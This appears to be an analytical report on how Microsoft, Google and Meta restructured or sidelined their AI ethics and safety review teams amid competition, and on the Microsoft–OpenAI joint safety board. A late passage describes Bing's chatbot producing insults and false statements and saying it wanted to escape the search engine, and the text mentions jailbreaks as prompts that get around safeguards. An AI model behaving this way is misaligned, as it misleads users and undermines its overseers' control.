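Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI, which dates from 2019; the AI Red Team; and Aether, a committee that works on responsible-AI research. Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, chaired the Responsible AI Council, which sat above all three. Crampton presented their leadership as a sign of Microsoft's commitment, but according to Montgomery, Scott was also one of the two executives pressing for speed.

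The surviving office could not automatically replace the closed team. According to Microsoft's 2026 transparency report, the office gives extra scrutiny to uses of AI that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A tool that imitates painters does not clearly meet any of these criteria. Microsoft has since closed some of this gap by adopting requirements in 2023 for all its generative AI products, whether or not their use is sensitive.

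Microsoft answered criticism of the closure by telling Platformer that, over six years, it had increased the number of people in its product teams and Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for applying its AI principles. The company has published two headcounts that help test this claim.

| Published | People working on responsible AI | Full-time | Who counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Nearly 350 | 129 | Full-time staff, plus people with responsible AI as a core part of another job |
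| May 2024 | Over 400 | More than half | Subject experts and people who build compliance processes, in research, policy, engineering, sales and other functions |
| 2025 | No figure in the governance chapter | No figure | Microsoft describes roles instead |
| September 2026 | No figure in the governance chapter | No figure | Microsoft describes roles and counts reviews instead |

The first headcount, in Crampton's post, is not evidence of growth by itself. It also includes many people for whom responsible AI was only part of the job. Former ethics and society staff who moved to design teams could still have counted towards the 350, so Microsoft could have closed the team and lost only seven people from its total.

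The second headcount is better evidence of growth. Microsoft reported that the total rose by 16.6%, or about 58 people, in the second half of 2023. More than half of the new total, at least 200 people, worked on responsible AI full-time, compared with 129 in May 2023. Full-time staff increased by more than the total did, so some part-timers probably became full-time. This fits Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024), which reported that the additional members included existing employees as well as new hires. Even so, the increase of at least 70 full-time staff was much larger than the final cut of seven.

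The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, was less impressed in *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024). It estimated that 400 people, many part-time, were equivalent to about 300 full-time staff, or at most 4% of the company's AI workforce. It also criticized Microsoft's definition of responsible AI as too broad, citing research on an Excel add-in that helps users check AI-generated code, which it thought closer to market research than to safety.

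That objection to the definition is fair, but another of the group's examples is weaker. The group criticised Microsoft for counting work on scientific discovery as responsible AI. In the 2024 report, that work belongs to a programme that gives outside academics access to AI models, so it is weak evidence of what the 400 employees do.

The governance chapter of Microsoft's 2025 report describes a chain of roles in each division. A corporate vice president is accountable for compliance, a division lead runs the process, and "champions" help their colleagues follow the rules. The chapter gives no updated headcount to compare with the earlier 400.

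The 2026 report has more figures, but they measure the amount of work done. Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, about ten every working day. It also reviewed more than 450 sensitive uses, almost a quarter of those it has handled since 2019. The AI Red Team completed more than 100 operations in 2025, about 50% more than in 2024.

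These figures show that the programme is busy, but they would rise with the number of AI launches even if each review became shorter. Without knowing how many reviewers Microsoft has, outsiders cannot work out how much time each product gets. Microsoft has also automated part of the process. Employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and the system directs them to the requirements that apply. The company says it has added quality checks to make sure the assessments are suitable.

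### A central team or embedded staff

Crampton's main argument for embedding was that no single team or discipline could do the job. Microsoft was adding OpenAI's technology to Bing, Edge, its office software and Azure at roughly the same time. A team of seven could not have followed all this work closely, and a team of 30 would have struggled. Embedded specialists know their product and can often fix a problem before it needs a written report.

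In Microsoft's current structure, senior leaders choose the champions from their own organisations, and an embedded reviewer's job still conflicts with the manager's launch date. One clear advantage is that a vice president accountable for both the product and its safety can order a fix, which the ethics and society team apparently could not. But that vice president may decide the fix can wait. A champion with another main job then has to decide how hard to press someone who influences their career.

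Embedded staff may also miss risks that several products share. In October 2022 Microsoft was adding DALL-E 2 to both Image Creator and its Designer app. If the model could imitate living artists in one, it probably could in the other. A central team could raise the problem once for both. Specialists in separate groups might never share their findings, and one product might block artists' names while the other allowed them. This matters more when a company relies on a partner's model, because a fault in the model or its training data can appear in every product that uses it, and no single product group is responsible for raising it with the partner.

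Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, had visited Microsoft several years earlier and believed the company sincerely wanted to do the right thing. But she doubted that embedding would last by itself, and told Meyer that Microsoft's ethics work was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team at the centre. One plausible reason is that few people outside the company would notice if a design group stopped replacing its ethics specialist, whereas the closure of a central team made the news.

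Microsoft's own comparison also supports having a strong centre. Crampton wrote that Microsoft had modelled its approach on its work in privacy, security and accessibility. In security, which mixes the two systems, product teams do much of the work but central engineering teams check that they have followed the rules, according to Microsoft's 2024 report.

Microsoft has since moved its responsible-AI work in the same direction. In 2023 it hired or reassigned more full-time staff to work on central infrastructure, red teaming and checks on whether products were ready to launch. It requires experts from outside the product team to red-team generative AI products it considers high-risk. In 2025 the Office of Responsible AI started an Emerging Technologies programme, which advises product teams on new capabilities that formal policy may not yet cover, such as AI that remembers its users or operates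 a computer for them.

The programme's purpose resembles that of the ethics and society team, which the former employee said had created rules where none existed. This suggests that Microsoft still needed someone to do at least part of that job centrally. However, the programme focuses on advanced capabilities, and Microsoft does not describe it as a replacement for the designers and philosophers who once worked with product groups.

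Embedded staff also need somewhere to take their concerns if their manager overrules them. Microsoft reported in 2026 that it had updated its whistleblower policy to address concerns about AI, and employees can report possible AI incidents anonymously. These channels are useful for reporting misconduct and past failures, but they are less suited to ordinary disagreements before a launch, such as whether an image generator should accept the names of living artists.

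## Responding to a rival's launch: Google and Meta

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and its competition with Google had similar effects, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the closure of its ethics and society team. Google and Meta had no such partnership, and OpenAI was only a competitor to them when it released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The changes they made in the following months are therefore better evidence of the effects of rivalry alone. Both companies were also laying off thousands of people at the time, however, which makes those effects harder to isolate.

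### Before ChatGPT: Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Google pushed out both leaders of its Ethical AI team before ChatGPT existed, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021. The dispute was about fairness in Google's AI research, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). A Washington Post article, also published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), reported that Google fired Gebru for a paper criticising large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Google said at the time that she had resigned.

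Google then set up a responsible AI centre of expertise under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, according to *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*. Croak promised to double the ethics team. But more than a dozen current and former employees told Bloomberg that the two exits were a turning point. Nyalleng Moorosi, then a Google researcher, recalled "a scary time". Another former employee said managers had discouraged their work on fairness so often that it affected their performance review.

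Timnit Gebru told The Washington Post that ChatGPT had not taken power away from Google's ethics staff because they had never had any. "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting," she said. She thought Google had been slow to release its AI because it had no strong business reason to risk its reputation.

Her first claim does not fit all of Google's teams. Google created the Responsible Innovation team in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, and the team checked projects against the company's AI principles. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (Dave, 2024) reports that the team stopped the release of image generators and of voice-synthesis algorithms that people could have used to make deepfakes. Her second claim fits better, because Google lost little by accepting the team's refusals while nobody else was winning customers with such products.

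### The code red

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red" in December 2022 and reassigned teams to build competing AI products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT*. Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, a council of senior executives met to review Google's plans. The New York Times saw a slide presentation showing that the company intended to unveil more than 20 products in 2023. One was Image Generation Studio, which creates and edits pictures, although Google's reviewers had stopped image generators before.

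The slides also set different safety standards for different products. For a version of Google's search engine with chatbot features, the priorities were factual accuracy, safety and getting rid of misinformation. For some other products, Google would try to curb hate, toxicity, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them, for instance by blocking certain words. Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten the process for assessing and reducing harms, according to The Washington Post, which cited The New York Times. Google spokesperson Lily Lin said the company was still testing its AI internally to make sure it was "helpful and safe".

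This is unusually direct evidence that a competitor's launch changed a company's safety reviews, because it comes from Google's own planning documents from the weeks after the launch. But Google was already under pressure before ChatGPT. It had begun letting some consumers try its own chatbot, LaMDA, in August 2022, and a former engineer, Blake Lemoine, said the company had planned a full release by the end of that year. Some employees had also complained for years that fear of bad publicity kept good technology off the market, and ChatGPT's success strengthened their case.

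### The launch of Bard

Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team, called her group together that December and suggested that they might have to compromise to speed up releases. Google scores its products in several categories to decide whether they are ready for the public. Gennai said products would still need 100% in areas such as child safety, but might not have to reach 99% in fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. "We might be at 80, 85 percent, or something," she said, according to Bloomberg.

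Bloomberg did not report how Google calculates these scores. If they are the share of tests a product passes, going from 99% to 85% would allow 15 times as many failures.

Google's Bard chatbot was the first big test of the new approach. Employees who tried it before launch reported that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and that its answers on scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February 2023 one employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed.

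In March, members of Gennai's team concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterwards and called it an "experiment".

Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

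The two accounts differ on how much Gennai did to weaken the warning, but in both, Google's reviewers could not block the launch. The executives who could block it were also responsible for catching up with OpenAI.

Bloomberg's reporting draws on accounts from 18 current and former workers and on internal documents. People who talk to journalists about their employer are probably unhappier than average, and some employees thought Google had done enough checks and Bard was safer than competing chatbots. But the warnings appear in screenshots, so the evidence for them doesn't rely on the workers' recollections or attitudes.

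Ethics staff also told Bloomberg that Google had instructed them not to get in the way of generative AI products or try to kill them. Most ethics reviews of products were voluntary, according to two employees. The exceptions included customer deals and products at Google Cloud, and sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. The responsible-AI team lost at least three people in January 2023, including its head of governance, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, cut about 12,000 jobs. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in these teams.

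The reviewers did still change some products. Google's Responsible Innovation team could not decide whether or when the company released a chatbot, but it could influence how. Its work led Google to limit Bard's use of personal pronouns so that people would be less likely to treat it as human. The team carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023.

### Moving Google's reviewers

In April 2023 Google merged its Brain research group with DeepMind, the London lab it had bought in 2014, to create Google DeepMind. Pichai said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", and Fortune (2023) called it Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. The merger also changed who reviewed Google's models. By the end of the year, a Responsibility and Safety Council inside Google DeepMind was responsible for ethical reviews of the most advanced ones, including Gemini. The Responsible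 Innovation team had therefore lost the job of reviewing Google's most important models before Google broke up the team.

Google broke up the team in January 2024, the month Gennai left her role. It moved about 90% of the team's roughly 30 people to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services, and left the rest where they were. Dave's sources said nobody appeared to have lost their job, but some did not know how future reviews would work. Google's spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, said the change put the team at the centre of "well-established trust and safety efforts" and would help it do more. He declined to say how Google would review AI projects in future.

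Pichai made a larger change that April, when his memo *Building for our AI future* announced that the responsible-AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He said other responsibility teams had recently joined trust and safety, where Google was investing more in testing. He also promised standard launch requirements for AI features and more red teaming.

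These were sensible reasons, and they resemble Microsoft's argument for embedded staff. But Pichai introduced the whole reorganisation as a way to improve "velocity and execution". He did not explain what would happen when a safety reviewer's findings slowed things down.

Google came under similar pressure in 2026. It had briefly led the field with Gemini 3 in late 2025, which led OpenAI to declare its own code red. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by August, Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed several release dates and Google's models trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic, particularly at coding. One DeepMind engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time because "it is a race".

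DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive that month to become chairman (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations from Google's headquarters in California. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* described the aim as gaining momentum against the two labs. Google was by then also one of Anthropic's largest investors, but that had not removed the pressure to beat it.

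A few weeks later, Google decided to move its AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) described the move as part of a wider reorganisation in early September.

The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying chatbots' psychological effects on people, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Staff feared they would lose independence and access to the work of Gemini's developers, and so might not know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

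Google denied that the move would affect its safety programmes. It said "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would strengthen their ability to inform the safety of its models and products.

That is hard to reconcile with Pichai's reason for moving responsible-AI staff into DeepMind in 2024, which was to put them near the people building models. Google may have learned something in the meantime that changed its mind, but it has not said what. The staff's worry also has a precedent from 2022, when Google moved the Responsible Innovation team into global affairs and some members feared they would end up protecting Google more than its users.

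Moving out of DeepMind could make it easier for the team to deliver bad news, because it no longer reports to the people responsible for releasing Gemini. The team may also have a more direct route to decisions than it had at DeepMind, if the head of global affairs still sits on the executive council that reviewed Google's AI plans after ChatGPT launched. Whether these benefits outweigh the loss of access depends mainly on how early the team receives each model, which Google has not made public.

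Rivalry is a less certain cause here than it was in 2022. An engineer told Nolan that Google usually responds to underperformance with "a huge reorg" that sets new priorities and divides compute differently. The safety team may have moved as part of a wider reorganization. Competition would still be an indirect cause in that case, but nobody has published a slide from 2026 that connects the team's move to a rival's product.

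Google's safety staff now work in at least two parts of the company. The responsibility team has joined global affairs, which also included trust and safety when Google enlarged that team in 2024, while some safety research remains in DeepMind. Google says many of its teams work on AI safety but has not said how many people do that work.

DeepMind has also lost safety staff for reasons unrelated to a competitor's launch. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on its AI safety team, resigned in June 2026 over Google's deal to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals, while Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions and lost its military business.

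### Meta disperses its Responsible AI team

Meta had released a chatbot, BlenderBot, three months before ChatGPT. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that people had found it boring "because it was made safe". This explanation was not entirely fair, since BlenderBot had also made racist comments, but it could easily turn a company against its reviewers. The same month, one employee told The Washington Post that colleagues were circulating memos urging Meta to approve AI products faster. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, said the company wanted efficient reviews but that "the priority is to make the right decisions".

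Meta's first cut to this kind of work came too early to be a response to ChatGPT. It closed its responsible innovation group about a year before it dispersed the Responsible AI team in November 2023, according to Startup Daily's *Not responsible*. Like Google, Meta was already willing to lose such staff before it came under pressure to move faster.

Meta's Responsible AI team, formed in 2019, looked for problems in how the company built its AI, such as training data that was not diverse enough. According to Verdict, Meta moved most of the team to its generative AI group and the rest to the division that builds AI infrastructure. A spokesperson said Meta would continue to prioritise and invest in safe and responsible AI, and that the former members would keep supporting that work across the company.

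Competition is a likely reason. Meta had formed the generative AI group in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's launch, and The Information, which broke the story, reported that Meta was moving the staff to put more resources into generative AI. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* collected several other explanations from outside experts:

- Meta was in its "year of efficiency" and had already laid off some of the team.
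- Ethics staff may work better when they sit near engineers.
- Meta may have expected new laws to make compliance more urgent than advice from an internal ethics team.

The efficiency explanation is plausible, because the earlier layoffs had happened whether or not rivals mattered. Working near engineers is a good reason to move people to the generative AI group, where they could influence new products, but a weaker reason to split the team between two divisions. Kashyap Kompella, the analyst who made the argument about working near engineers, also thought companies needed a separate layer of AI governance. The legal explanation seems the weakest, since a company preparing for new AI laws would probably want to keep its AI specialists together.

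The dispersal made the work harder to follow from outside. There was no longer a team whose size or output outsiders could check, and a former member who joined the generative AI group might have worked on safety full time or not at all.

### Automating Meta's risk reviews

In May 2025 Meta split its AI organisation into smaller teams to develop products faster but cut no jobs, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). A few days later, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported a change that mattered more for reviewers, citing internal documents that showed Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the risk assessments for new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

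Until then, human assessors had to approve a feature before it could reach billions of users. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. Humans still review some projects, including those that raise new risks, but in most cases the product team decides whether to request a human review.

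Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", auditing the results and keeping human experts for new and complicated issues. But Allyn and Bond saw documents showing that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

Both could be true if most changes in those areas are minor. A new button in an app for teenagers, for example, does not need a committee's review. But the system can assess a project only from the information the product team provides, and Meta evaluates that team partly on how quickly it launches. Zvika Krieger, the company's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

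Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, argued for automation. She said that human reviewers can only do so much in a given time, and that automated systems could cut duplicated work if people kept checks on them. This is a fair point, and a good system at Meta, or at Microsoft, which has a similar questionnaire, could leave reviewers more time for hard cases.

Allyn and Bond named competition from TikTok, OpenAI and Snap as one reason for Meta's change. Politics was another. Employees learned of the plan soon after Meta ended its fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hate speech, while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was courting President Trump. Meta said only that it wanted to simplify decisions. The effect of AI rivals is therefore hard to isolate, and much of the review work concerned social media features unrelated to chatbots.

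Meta told staff that its Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions and oversight for products and user data in the EU, where the law requires large platforms to police themselves more strictly. Meta faces mostly the same competitors in Europe as in the United States, so its different approach there probably has more to do with law than with rivalry. But the announcement did not promise that humans would do the European reviews.

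### Meta's layoffs in 2026

On 20 May 2026 Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and a person familiar with the plan said the company was moving another 7,000 to AI projects. NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026) reported the cuts in the context of a race in which Meta trailed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta said it wanted to become more efficient and "offset other investments", according to Semafor's *Meta, Microsoft shrink workforce amid AI spending* (2026). It had forecast almost doubling its capital spending that year.

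It is not known whether responsible-AI staff were among the people laid off or reassigned. When NPR asked which teams were growing and which were shrinking, Meta spokesperson Erica Sackin declined to say.

Meta's overall cut of 10% fell unevenly across teams. Orosz (2026), in *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*, reported that some teams lost 30 to 40% of their people and struggled to keep up. Meta also moved a further 20 to 30% of the engineers in infrastructure and product groups to labeling data for training AI. Orosz also described an Instagram fault that let people take over an account by asking an AI bot to change the account's email address. A pre-launch review should catch a fault like that, but nobody has shown that Meta missed it because a reviewer had left.

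Meta had planned to go much further. According to a Reuters investigation that Orosz quotes, Zuckerberg and his senior staff, impressed by Asian start-ups organised around AI, drew up a plan in January 2026 to shrink many teams by 60% and have AI do much of their work. Zuckerberg dropped the plans for a second round of layoffs in November after employees revolted. This rivalry was broader than Google's reaction to ChatGPT, since Meta was copying how other companies organised themselves rather than responding to a particular product.

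Reviewers could have been an obvious target for cuts because Meta had already automated much of their work. This is a reason to ask Meta whether it cut them, but it isn't evidence that it did.

### How the two companies compare

| Company and date | Position against rivals | Company's stated reason | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, December 2022 to March 2023 | ChatGPT had just launched | A limited, experimental release of Bard | Reviewers stayed but could not stop the launch; layoffs took at least three responsible-AI staff |
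| Google, January 2024 | Still catching up in generative AI | To strengthen and expand the work | About 27 of 30 moved to trust and safety |
| Google, September 2026 | Its best model was months late | To bring responsibility teams together | About 90 moved to global affairs; Google refused some transfer requests |
| Meta, November 2023 | A year after ChatGPT | Continued investment in safe AI | Most joined the generative AI group, others AI infrastructure |
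| Meta, spring 2025 | Competing with OpenAI, TikTok and others | To simplify decisions | Product teams took over most decisions; effect on reviewers' jobs unknown |
| Meta, May 2026 | Behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Efficiency and the cost of other investments | Effect on safety staff unknown |

Google changed its reviews within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, and its slides and staff meetings show the connection. Meta's changes came a year or more after the launch and overlapped with cost-cutting and a change in its politics. Rivalry probably contributed to Meta's changes, but the evidence is much weaker than for Google in early 2023.

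Neither company has said that it moved responsible-AI staff because of a competitor. Google said first that it wanted them closer to the models, and later that it wanted its responsibility teams closer to each other. Meta has talked more openly about making things simpler and giving product teams control. In both cases, people closer to the launch often ended up with more say over the risks.

Google and Meta differed most in how they reorganized their responsible-AI staff. Google mostly kept its reviewers together or moved them in large groups, so employees and journalists could follow a team of 90 from one division to another and ask what it had lost. Meta spread its Responsible AI team among other groups, so employees and journalists no longer had a team by that name to ask about when the company laid off 8,000 people two and a half years later.

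## Who can stop a release when two companies share a model

Google's reviewers could not stop the launch of Bard, but they worked for the same company as the executives who approved it. When Microsoft puts an OpenAI model into a product, reviewers at both companies may have reasons to object, but neither group has authority over the other company's managers. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Deployment Safety Board to review frontier models jointly before release. Former OpenAI employees, journalists and trial witnesses have since described several occasions in 2022 and 2023 when one of the companies ignored the board or tried to avoid it.

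### What the board does

Microsoft (2023) described the board in a paper for the UK AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies held that November. Microsoft and OpenAI established the board's processes in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required them. A review has several steps:

1. The companies have jointly defined capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs a review. A model that reaches one goes to the board before its first release or "downstream deployment", which probably means its use in a product.
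2. Staff at both companies prepare detailed documents on how they looked for risks, measured them and reduced them. These cover red teaming and, where appropriate, tests by outsiders. The staff use Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and OpenAI's experience of releasing models.
3. The board reviews the model. Part of its job is to discover what the model can do, since developers often do not know all of a model's abilities when they finish training it.
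4. Microsoft then reviews the product separately. It checks whether safeguards such as content filters work well enough in the finished product. OpenAI has no stated role at this step.

Microsoft said that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through the joint review. But in describing the board, it did not name the members, give the thresholds or explain what happens if the two companies disagree.

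The missing rule on disagreement could greatly affect how often dangerous models are released. Suppose each company's reviewers would mistakenly pass a dangerous model 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If both companies must approve a release, the model gets through 4% of the time. If one approval is enough, it gets through 36% of the time. But requiring both approvals would also delay more safe models. If each company's reviewers wrongly object to 10% of safe models, the board would hold up 19% of them. A partner that is also a competitor might object just to slow the other company down.

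Real reviewers would probably make some of the same mistakes, because both companies' staff rely on the same documents. A second approval would then add less protection than these numbers suggest.

Some evidence suggests that the joint committee did not approve everything. In winter 2022 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. The committee may have refused the other two or not approved them yet. Either way, the directors were relying on Altman to tell them what it had decided.

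The joint board is separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive. It is also separate from the Safety and Security Committee, which became an independent committee of OpenAI's directors in 2024, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

Press accounts sometimes merge different disputes about the joint board, partly because most of them involve some version of GPT-4.

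| Event | Model | Company that wanted to go ahead | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, late 2022 | Early version of GPT-4 | Microsoft | Whether Microsoft used GPT-4 without the board's approval |
| Changes to GPT-4, winter 2022 | GPT-4 with three enhancements | OpenAI | Whether Altman misinformed OpenAI's directors about what the board had approved |
| Bing Chat launch, February 2023 | GPT-4, before OpenAI announced it | Microsoft | Whether Microsoft launched too early, against OpenAI's advice |
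| Claimed exemption, 2023 | Probably GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | Whether Altman falsely said that lawyers had exempted the model from review |

### The Bing test in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI's governance team in 2022, said in a June 2024 New York Times article that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval before the test. By his account, the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

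Microsoft denied this. Its spokesperson, Frank Shaw, said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, and that a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it. OpenAI's statement to the newspaper said the company was proud of its safety record and did not mention India.

Shaw's reference to a predecessor is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in a 2023 paper that the joint board itself had reviewed GPT-4. The board may have taken its current form after 2021, but by Microsoft's account some kind of joint review existed at the time of the India test.

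Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sceptical of Kokotajlo in 2024, noting that this was his only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft had denied it. The doubt was reasonable then, because he was repeating what others had told him.

His account looks stronger now. Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises a New Yorker investigation. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft confirmed this after the investigation came out in April 2026, but it quotes no statement from the company, so the timing is uncertain.

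The reported confirmation was about which model Microsoft used. Evidence that Microsoft lacked the board's approval comes from former OpenAI employees and from journalists with sources inside the company. These accounts agree, although some of the journalists may have spoken to the same people.

Shaw's denial may have been an honest mistake. According to Semafor, Microsoft said in February 2023 that it had begun testing chat features in India in late 2020 with "earlier models". If Microsoft put GPT-4 into an experiment that had been running for two years, a spokesperson might not have known.

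OpenAI's directors heard about the test only by chance. According to Madhyamam, Altman did not mention it at a board meeting, and Tasha McCauley, then a director, learned of it informally afterward. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the episode had been "kind of completely ignored".

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until it closed her team in late 2024, testified about the test in May 2026. She said the model itself did not pose a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. OpenAI's lawyers also got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

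Campbell's argument is persuasive because a low-risk model lets companies find out whether a review works with little risk of harm. If Microsoft could skip the review for a small test without consequences, its managers would have less reason to wait for approval when a delay would cost more. None of these accounts mentions a penalty for Microsoft.

The board was supposed to decide whether a small test of a modest model could skip a full review, but it could not make that decision if it learned about the test from users' complaints.

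The test also shows that a lab's safety team has limited power once a partner has its model. OpenAI's reviewers could refuse to approve a release, but Microsoft already had a copy of the model and ran the search engine. To stop Microsoft, OpenAI would have needed a contractual right to withdraw the model, or managers willing to confront their largest investor.

Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI had advised against the India test. This may be true, but it does not fit well with Kokotajlo's claim that the board learned of the test only after it began. Madhyamam may have confused the test with the launch of Bing Chat a few months later.

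### The warning about Bing Chat

Microsoft launched its new chatbot to a limited group of users in February 2023. OpenAI had warned against launching too soon with an unreleased version of GPT-4, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (Dixit, 2023). OpenAI worried that it would be hard to keep the chatbot from giving inaccurate and strange answers.

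Users soon found that Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced insults, false statements and sulky replies. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. According to Fortune (2023), people in India appear to have used the chatbot months earlier, so Microsoft could have known about some of the problems.

Microsoft responded by limiting the chatbot's replies, and it took months before users could have long conversations without outbursts. In March, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks (Fortune, 2023), so its customers had been using the model before OpenAI announced it.

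Microsoft's defence is that it prepared carefully. Its president, Brad Smith, said that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the chatbot's potential harms before launch. According to the paper for the UK summit, Microsoft and OpenAI red-teamed the model together, then a team of experts tested the chatbot over many rounds, while other testers used it as ordinary customers would. Microsoft also developed new ways to measure harmful content, answers that sources did not support, and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards.

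The paper presents the limited preview and the cap on conversation length as parts of this process. But Microsoft added the cap after the chatbot had misbehaved in public. The limited preview reduced the number of people affected, as one did with Image Creator, but it also meant that customers found faults that testers had missed or Microsoft had not fixed.

The Bing Chat launch differs from the India test because Microsoft says it had approval. Microsoft's claim and the report of OpenAI's warning could both be true. The joint review may have looked mainly for dangerous abilities, while OpenAI's staff worried that the chatbot would embarrass both companies. The warning and the approval may also have come from different people. In either case, OpenAI's advice could not block the launch.

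Some Microsoft executives had a similar complaint about OpenAI, according to Dixit. OpenAI gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice of the public test of ChatGPT in November 2022, when Microsoft was still building OpenAI's models into Bing, which would compete with ChatGPT for the same users. The report describes OpenAI notifying Microsoft of the launch rather than asking its permission.

Rivalry with Google gave Microsoft a reason to hurry, and ChatGPT's success probably added to the pressure. The partnership gave Microsoft a model it could launch without waiting for OpenAI to release it. It is difficult to say how much the rivalry and the partnership each contributed to the launch.

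The partnership may also have made it harder for OpenAI to press its objections. Less than a month before the Bing launch, Microsoft had agreed to invest about $10 billion more in OpenAI. A lab that depends on its partner for money and computing power has good reasons to avoid a public fight over a chatbot. However, nobody has shown that the investment affected what OpenAI said, and the Wall Street Journal's report suggests that OpenAI staff did object privately.

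### Mira Murati's evidence

Microsoft pressed ahead in India and with Bing Chat, but the joint board also had to review models that OpenAI wanted to release itself. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described an attempt to skip such a review in sworn video testimony that a court heard on 6 May 2026.

Musk sued Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, later left and now has a competing AI company.

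Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026).

Murati had checked the claim with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its top lawyer in 2021, and found that his account did not match Altman's, according to *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026), a copy of The Verge's court report. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

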